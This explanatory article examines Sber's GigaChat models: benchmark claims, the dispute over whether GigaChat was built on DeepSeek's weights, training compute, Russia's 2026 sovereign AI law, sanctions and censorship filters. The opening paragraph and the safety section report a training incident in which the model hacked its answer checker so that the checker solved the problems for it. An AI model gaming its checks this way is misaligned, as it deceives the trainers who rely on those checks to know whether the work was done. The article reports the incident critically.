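Sber also listed among its achievements a training incident in which the model hacked the system that checked its answers, and the checker began solving the mathematics problems for it. This took some skill, but it is also a well-known failure of training by reward, in which a model learns to pass the check without doing the task. Anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised for hours has good reason to worry about this failure.

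The 40% gain in speed is possible but hard to assess. Each token now uses 41 billion parameters instead of 28 billion, which should make the model slower. Sber attributed the gain to better infrastructure and model improvements. Sparse attention would help most with long texts, so the gain may depend heavily on how long the texts are.

GigaChat 4 ranks among the leading open models on some tests but not others. In Sber's summary scores, it is first for dialogue in Russian, with 86 points to 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 71.3%, ahead of DeepSeek's 61.8%, about level with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and behind the French Mistral Large 4 at 77.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 23.9% to DeepSeek's 43.4%.

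Sber also chose which models to compare GigaChat 4 with, and Faisal points out that it left out Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, two of the very best open models. The comparison didn't include any closed models either. Faisal adds that no independent evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 by 28 November. GigaChat 4 was a strong open model, especially in Russian, but Sber's results don't show that it matched the best models.

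### The dispute over DeepSeek's weights

Critics suspect that Sber built GigaChat 3 on the weights of DeepSeek V3, mainly because the model's configuration file names the DeepSeek V3 class, the code for the model's layers. The team calls the architecture "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but says it trained the models from scratch on its own corpus. When it released 3.1, it said the model was not a DeepSeek fine-tune, AI-Radar reported.

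The class name is weak evidence about where the weights came from, as it was for the open model of 2024, which also used DeepSeek's code. The same name appears in *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B-MLX-4bit*, a version of the small 3.1 Lightning that the outside developer RockTalk converted for Apple computers, yet DeepSeek never published a V3 model with 10 billion parameters that could have been copied.

Using DeepSeek's class is also practical because popular programs for running language models already support it. Sber lost this advantage when it added new layers in 3.5. According to that model's card, users need to download special versions of two such programs first.

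Differences in structure make simple copying impossible but don't rule out a more elaborate adaptation:

- **Layers.** A developer can copy a model's layers and then insert or remove some. A different number of layers shows only that the model is not an unaltered copy.
- **Attention heads.** Each layer runs several attention computations, or heads, in parallel. A different number changes the shapes of the matrices, so the old weights no longer fit. A developer could merge or split heads, but this would damage the model and require a lot of retraining.
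- **Tokenizer.** With a new set of tokens, the model needs new numbers to represent them, but the layers in between can stay. The makers of RuadaptQwen adapted a Chinese model to Russian in this way, so GigaChat's own tokenizer proves little.

The checkpoints for 3.5, which are copies of the parameters that the team saved during training and later published, could be much stronger evidence. A model that starts from random numbers predicts text very badly at first and improves over trillions of tokens, while one that starts from DeepSeek's weights is competent almost from the beginning. Faking a convincing series of checkpoints would take much of the work of real training. The strength of this evidence depends on how early the first checkpoint is, and it applies directly only to 3.5, which differs from GigaChat 3 in size and attention layers.

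The base models' scores are some indirect evidence that the earlier generation was not built on DeepSeek's weights. The base version of GigaChat 3.1 scored 79.9% on MMLU, while the base version of DeepSeek V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, scored 87.5%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, GigaChat led 68.0% to 62.4%. A model built on DeepSeek's weights would probably have kept more of the general knowledge that MMLU tests, although long retraining can erase some of it.

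Both companies' weights are public, so anyone with enough computer memory could test the suspicion more directly by comparing the models' weight matrices. A fine-tuned model's matrices stay close to the original's instead of looking unrelated, as those from separate training runs do.

Sber's account is more likely, but "from scratch" means only that Sber didn't start from another model's weights. The training data for GigaChat 3 included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the model cards don't name the models that generated it. If DeepSeek's models generated some of it, GigaChat 3 was trained partly on their output.

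### Did Sber have enough computing power?

The critics' other argument is that Sber lacked the hardware to train such a model. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects it. With 36 billion active parameters and 14 trillion tokens, GigaChat 3 Ultra needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

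The token count is the weak point in this estimate. The 14 trillion figure comes from a product listing, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, and the team's own notes give no total. The cloud provider immers.cloud lists 20 trillion for Lightning on its page *GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B*. Antipov reports that Sber raised its target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion for GigaChat 4. A token count between 11 and 20 trillion would put the result for GigaChat 3 Ultra between 2.4 and 4.3 × 10²⁴.

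Nvidia's A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, and the H100 about 990 trillion. If training runs at 40% of those speeds, 3 × 10²⁴ operations would take one A100 about 280,000 days and one H100 about 88,000 days.

Little is known about Sber's processors after 2023. It had used 200 A100s at once to train ruGPT-3.5. Training GigaChat 3 on that many would have taken almost four years, and even 800 would have taken nearly a year. The GigaChat team's MERA entry for 3.1 lists 32 H100s, which would have taken more than seven years.

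But those 32 processors only ran the finished model for a test. Sber offers its flagship free to the public, which requires running many copies at once, so it almost certainly has far more hardware. To train GigaChat 3 in the eight months after GigaChat 2.0, Sber would have needed about 350 H100s or 1,100 A100s. A large bank could own or rent that many without announcing it, even under sanctions.

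The same method puts GigaChat 4's training at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly five months on 1,000 H100s. Training in FP8, as Sber did with 3.5, could cut that time by up to half. The missing hardware is a reason to ask Sber for details of its cluster, but not good evidence that the weights came from DeepSeek.

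## GigaChat in Russia's policy of sovereign AI

In July 2026 Russia adopted a law that made it legally relevant whether GigaChat derives from a Chinese model. The law creates a "sovereign" status for models that a Russian company has developed entirely by itself, and a less strict "national" status for models that may contain foreign open-source parts. Either status gives the developer a claim to state support and access to uses that the government can close to all other models.

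### How the law took shape

Vladimir Putin once said that a monopoly in AI would make its owner "ruler of the world", as РБК recalled in November 2026. Concrete policy came slowly. In 2023 the government said that companies seeking federal subsidies would have to use AI, but it never enacted the rule, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). In summer 2025 parliament passed a law that allows the Ministry of Digital Development to keep a register of data centres. The law took effect in March 2026. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes this as a tightening of state control.

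The ministry then published a bill on AI itself. In March, www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026) reported that the bill would require sovereign and national models to be made entirely in Russia using data from Russian sources. GigaChat could hardly have met this condition, since most of the web text used to train the 2024 open model was English. *GigaChat Family* also lists Common Crawl, an American archive of web pages, and StarCoder2, an international collection of program code, as sources.

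The bill lost most of its strict rules within a few months. A presidential council on civil law objected that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Denuo. The drafters removed a ban on cross-border AI services and the liability provisions, and made labelling of AI-generated content voluntary (www1.ru, *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*, 2026). In June the office of Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, told Российская газета that a sovereign model must be "fully developed in Russia". The office's description no longer mentioned Russian data.

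The State Duma passed the law on 8 July 2026. Putin signed it, and the government published it on 26 July (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). It covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives two Russian examples of such models, GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT.

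| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company under Russian control | Company under Russian control |
| Components | All from the Russian developer | May include foreign ones under an open licence, even whole models |
| User data | In Russian-owned data centres in Russia | In Russian-owned data centres in Russia |
| Content | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional values" | Must comply with Russian law and "traditional values" |
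| Computing cluster (draft rule) | At least 4 exaflops | At least 1 exaflop |

Developers of both sovereign and national models can receive financial and other support. Denuo adds that they may train on lawfully obtained or openly accessible copyrighted works, apparently without paying for them. From 1 March 2027, the government can decide where only sovereign or national models may be used. Systems running on another model by that date have until September 2032 to switch, as long as their data stays in Russia.

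According to the two law firms, the law itself gives sovereign models no advantage over national ones. A company that adapts Qwen, an open model from China's Alibaba, can therefore claim the same benefits as Sber, unless the government favours sovereign models in later rules.

Putin returned to the subject at Sber's AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026. He said that Russia was betting on sovereign foundation models, the state agency Прайм reported. According to Известия, he also proposed a new version of the national AI strategy that would run to 2036. He called for training models on Russian values. According to Коммерсантъ, he argued that AI would otherwise suggest foreign values to millions of people. This time he did not promise world domination and said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority.

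A day later the ministry published draft rules for checking the models, described in Коммерсантъ's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026). Developers would test their own models first and submit documents on the architecture, training and hardware. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming in Moscow would then examine the model through its API, with no limit on the number or content of its questions. A government commission would grant the status. The ministry estimates that compliance would cost all developers together 498 million rubles (about $6 million) over six years, very little compared with the cost of training a large model.

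### Would GigaChat qualify?

Sber meets the ownership test because the state holds a majority stake in Sberbank. According to Denuo, the Russian state or another Russian owner must control more than 50% of the votes in the developer, and companies controlled by such an owner also count.

The more important rule, on development, requires the Russian company to determine the model's characteristics at every stage. The whole process must also be reproducible, including "the matrix of initial coefficients" (the parameters' starting values). GigaChat meets the main part of this rule if Sber trained its models from scratch, as it says and as the evidence suggests. GigaChat 3 could qualify only as a national model if it had started from DeepSeek's weights.

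GigaChat also has little competition for the stricter status. bne IntelliNews cites tests by the exile newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which concluded that the other leading Russian models it examined all build on Qwen. Yandex confirms in its documentation that it trained Alice AI, the model behind its assistant, from the weights of Qwen3-235B because starting from random weights would have taken about ten times as long. bne IntelliNews considers GigaChat the only "technically" sovereign Russian AI, since its developers took inspiration from DeepSeek V3.

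GigaChat 3 might not qualify as sovereign if the examiners read the word "components" strictly, because it uses DeepSeek's code for its layers. But almost every developer trains models with foreign open-source software, so a reading that strict would leave Russia with no sovereign models. The examiners are also unlikely to repeat the training, which would take months on a large cluster.

The draft rule on computing power is harder to judge because Коммерсантъ does not mention which number format the rule uses. In the usual 16-bit format, 4 exaflops (4 quintillion operations a second) would take about 4,000 H100s or 13,000 of the older A100s. That is several times what Sber would have needed to train GigaChat 3 or GigaChat 4 within a few months. A model could therefore be entirely Russian and still fail the rule because its developer trained it on a smaller cluster.

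A ministry rule that excluded Sber, the state's own bank, would be odd, though. RB.RU reported that Maksut Shadaev, the minister of digital development, expects at least two sovereign models and a larger number of national ones, with the first candidates in spring 2027. GigaChat 4 will very likely be one of the sovereign models. The second would probably have to come from Yandex, which would need a large model that does not start from Qwen.

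### Open weights as a national foundation

The AI Alliance, to which Sber belongs, promotes its members' models as a common Russian foundation. It showed GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as the centrepiece of a joint exhibition and quoted a description of the project as "a declaration of technological sovereignty". Another of its articles quotes an expert who says that the members have built their models "as a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers" from the beginning. This is wrong for several of them. For example, the article praises T-Pro, from the Russian lender T-Bank, but tests cited by bne IntelliNews found that T-Pro 2.0 is based on Qwen.

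Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, has made a related case to foreign governments. He told Reuters in June 2026 that "friendly" states wanted models trained on local content, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Open weights suit such customers because they can run the model in their own data centres and adapt it to their own language without sending any data to a Russian bank.

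Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch, objected that the AI law would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex. GigaChat's open weights weaken that objection, because a smaller company can build a national model on them without Sber's permission.

Russian companies have mostly chosen Qwen instead, and model size may be part of the reason. T-Pro 2.0 and Cotype, from the mobile operator MTS, are based on Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. Sber had no open model close to that size until GigaChat 4 37B, which has a restrictive licence.

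### Chips, sanctions and money

The United States put full blocking sanctions on Sberbank in April 2022, which bar American companies from doing business with it. A separate embargo covers the Nvidia processors that most developers use to train models. Russian companies got around the embargo for years by buying through intermediaries in other countries. These grey imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to a few dozen in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe figures reported by bne IntelliNews.

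This fall in supply matters more than the price of processors. Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race* puts the cost of an advanced processor at $30,000 to $40,000, before the extra cost of bringing it into Russia. At that price, the 4,000 H100s for a 4-exaflop cluster would cost $120 million to $160 million, which a bank of Sberbank's size can afford. But with the usual eight processors to a server, the cluster would need 500 servers. Sber could perhaps have found that many in 2024, but not from the grey imports of 2026.

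Other sources of chips help little. Chinese manufacturers serve customers at home first, and Russian companies wait years for delivery. The Russian chip designer Baikal does not expect to launch its AI processors until about 2029 or 2030. In an earlier article, *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders*, bne IntelliNews still expected China to help. The AI Alliance's expert doubts that Russia will completely lose access to Chinese technology but thinks this access may become "more regulated".

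bne IntelliNews reports that Nvidia can also use network delays to work out which country a chip is in, and block those in Russia. If this is true, Nvidia could block even the processors that Sber already owns.

Russian AI developers spend far less than the largest American technology companies. bne IntelliNews puts the Russian developers' combined hardware budgets at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, compared with the at least $635 billion that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan to invest in 2026. The American figure includes buildings and much else besides AI hardware, but the gap, at more than 200 to 1, is too large for that to explain. Electricity is also short, and utilities in the Moscow region, where most of the developers work, have refused to connect new data centres.

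Sber does not seem to have published a separate spending figure for GigaChat. Two market sources told Mironenko only that the bank greatly increased its investment in chatbots after ChatGPT appeared. In March, www1.ru (2026) reported that Sber and Yandex were asking the state for tax deductions of 500 to 700 billion rubles, or $6 billion to $8.5 billion at the exchange rate of late 2026. This is at least twice the whole industry's hardware budget, although the deductions might cover several years and costs other than hardware. The analyst Eldar Murtazin said that the two companies were profitable, could pay for their own AI, and were trying to save money.

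### A model for the state

The economist Kiselev (2026) writes in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that GigaChat is a niche product for the domestic market, "particularly the state sector". The commentary gives no user numbers, and GigaChat is also a free chatbot for the general public, but the state is certainly a prominent customer.

GigaChat helps process the questions that the public sends in for Putin's annual televised phone-in. On the day it covered the release of GigaChat 4 in *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026), Ведомости also reported that Sber had expanded GigaChat's abilities for the programme. Putin also saw a demonstration of an updated GigaChat "operator" at AI Journey, according to РИА Новости.

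The new law will probably strengthen GigaChat's public-sector business. Профиль reported that Shadaev wants sovereign and national models to have priority in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ministries may then choose GigaChat because the rules leave them few alternatives, so growth in public customers would not be good evidence of its quality.

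### Political filtering

The GigaChat team has acknowledged that the API has a censorship filter. Mironenko describes the filter as a separate model and writes that Russian chatbots cannot discuss the war in Ukraine, LGBT rights or criticism of Putin. Mironenko considers Sber's filter so strict that GigaChat is "simply unusable".

That claim is too sweeping, since GigaChat answers ordinary questions about schoolwork, programming or cooking. Mironenko lists no test questions and gives no refusal rates, so the article doesn't show how often the filter blocks an answer or how far it extends beyond politics. The article was also written in 2025 or later, but before GigaChat 4. It is still credible that the bot avoids these subjects, because a state-controlled bank has strong reasons to keep its chatbot from criticizing the president or the war.

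A separate filter works only on Sber's own servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run GigaChat without it. Post-training may have taught the model to avoid some subjects, but a user with enough hardware can change that with further training.

The official check of values may miss this difference because, under the draft rules, the institute will question the model through its API. If Sber leaves its filter on, the institute will be testing the filter and the model together, and a pass would be weak evidence of how a downloaded copy behaves. The check also gives Sber a reason to make the filter stricter, because wrongly blocking a question harms Sber less than giving a forbidden answer during the test.

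### What Sber publishes about safety

The 2025 paper reports one test directly relevant to safety, ruHHH, which is part of the MERA benchmark. In it, a model sees two answers to the same request and has to pick the more honest, helpful or harmless one.

| | Honest | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.705 | 0.797 | 0.948 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.803 | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.931 |
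| GPT-4o | 0.852 | 0.729 | 0.862 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| GigaChat-A3B 1.5 (open) | 0.689 | 0.831 | 0.793 |

GigaChat 2 MAX matches the human score for harmlessness and narrowly beats Claude. All the harmlessness scores are multiples of 1/58, so this part of the test apparently has 58 questions, and GigaChat got one more right than Claude. Its nine-question gap to Sber's open model is more meaningful.

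Even a perfect score would not show that a model is safe, because recognizing the less harmful of two answers is easier than writing a harmless one, especially when a user is trying to trick the model. The paper says that Sber's trainers also consider safety when they rate sample answers, but it gives no results from attempts to make the models help with crimes or weapons.

The model cards for GigaChat 3.1 and 3.5 report no safety evaluation. This omission matters more than it would have for the closed models, because Sber cannot withdraw published weights or add a filter to other people's copies. Safety evaluation became even more important with GigaChat 4, because an agent with access to files and programs can do damage without writing anything offensive. ruHHH would miss, for example, the model's hacking of its answer checker during training.

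The state has so far been more specific about values than about security. RT reported that Putin said at AI Journey that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. The law requires developers to take security measures and document their models' limitations, but Denuo notes that it does not list the measures. Kasperskaya said the bill was "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and gave citizens almost no protection from automated decisions.

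### How far behind is Russia?

The ministry estimates that large Russian models are 6 to 12 months behind foreign ones, Профиль reported in November 2026. This is plausible if the comparison is with open Chinese models, since GigaChat 3.5 Ultra roughly matched DeepSeek V3.2 about seven months after that model's release. The lag behind the best American models must be longer, because the Chinese models trail those too.

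Most outside observers are more pessimistic, as Clark and Dubow were about earlier versions. Valery Babushkin, who wrote a book on machine learning systems, told Mironenko that Russia was "about a generation and a half" behind and would fall further behind because high interest rates made investment expensive. BFM.ru reported that participants at a Russian security conference in September 2026 also expected the gap to grow, but blamed a lack of computing power.

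Kiselev blames Russia's institutions. Owners cannot rely on the courts to protect a successful company from the elite, so many of the best engineers and founders have left, and research spending has barely grown as a share of the economy since 2010. This is a good explanation for why Russia has no OpenAI, but a weaker one for why Russian models are worse than Chinese ones, since a small circle also holds political power in China. Chips and money better explain that difference.

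The strongest argument for GigaChat as a sovereign model is that Sber could keep developing new versions without relying on foreign models. A Russian company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Alibaba does, so for today's systems a Chinese model is almost as secure as a Russian one. But if Alibaba stopped publishing its weights, developers who depend on Qwen would have no new versions to build on. Sber has its own data, tokenizer and training methods, and a team that has trained several large models.

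The strongest argument against it also concerns those future versions, each of which will need more computing power. For that, Sber depends on foreign processors that it can't buy openly and that Russia won't be able to replace before the end of the decade. The legal requirements for sovereignty cover who wrote the model and where the data centre is, but not who made the chips. GigaChat can therefore meet them in full while American export controls and Chinese delivery times largely determine how fast it improves.
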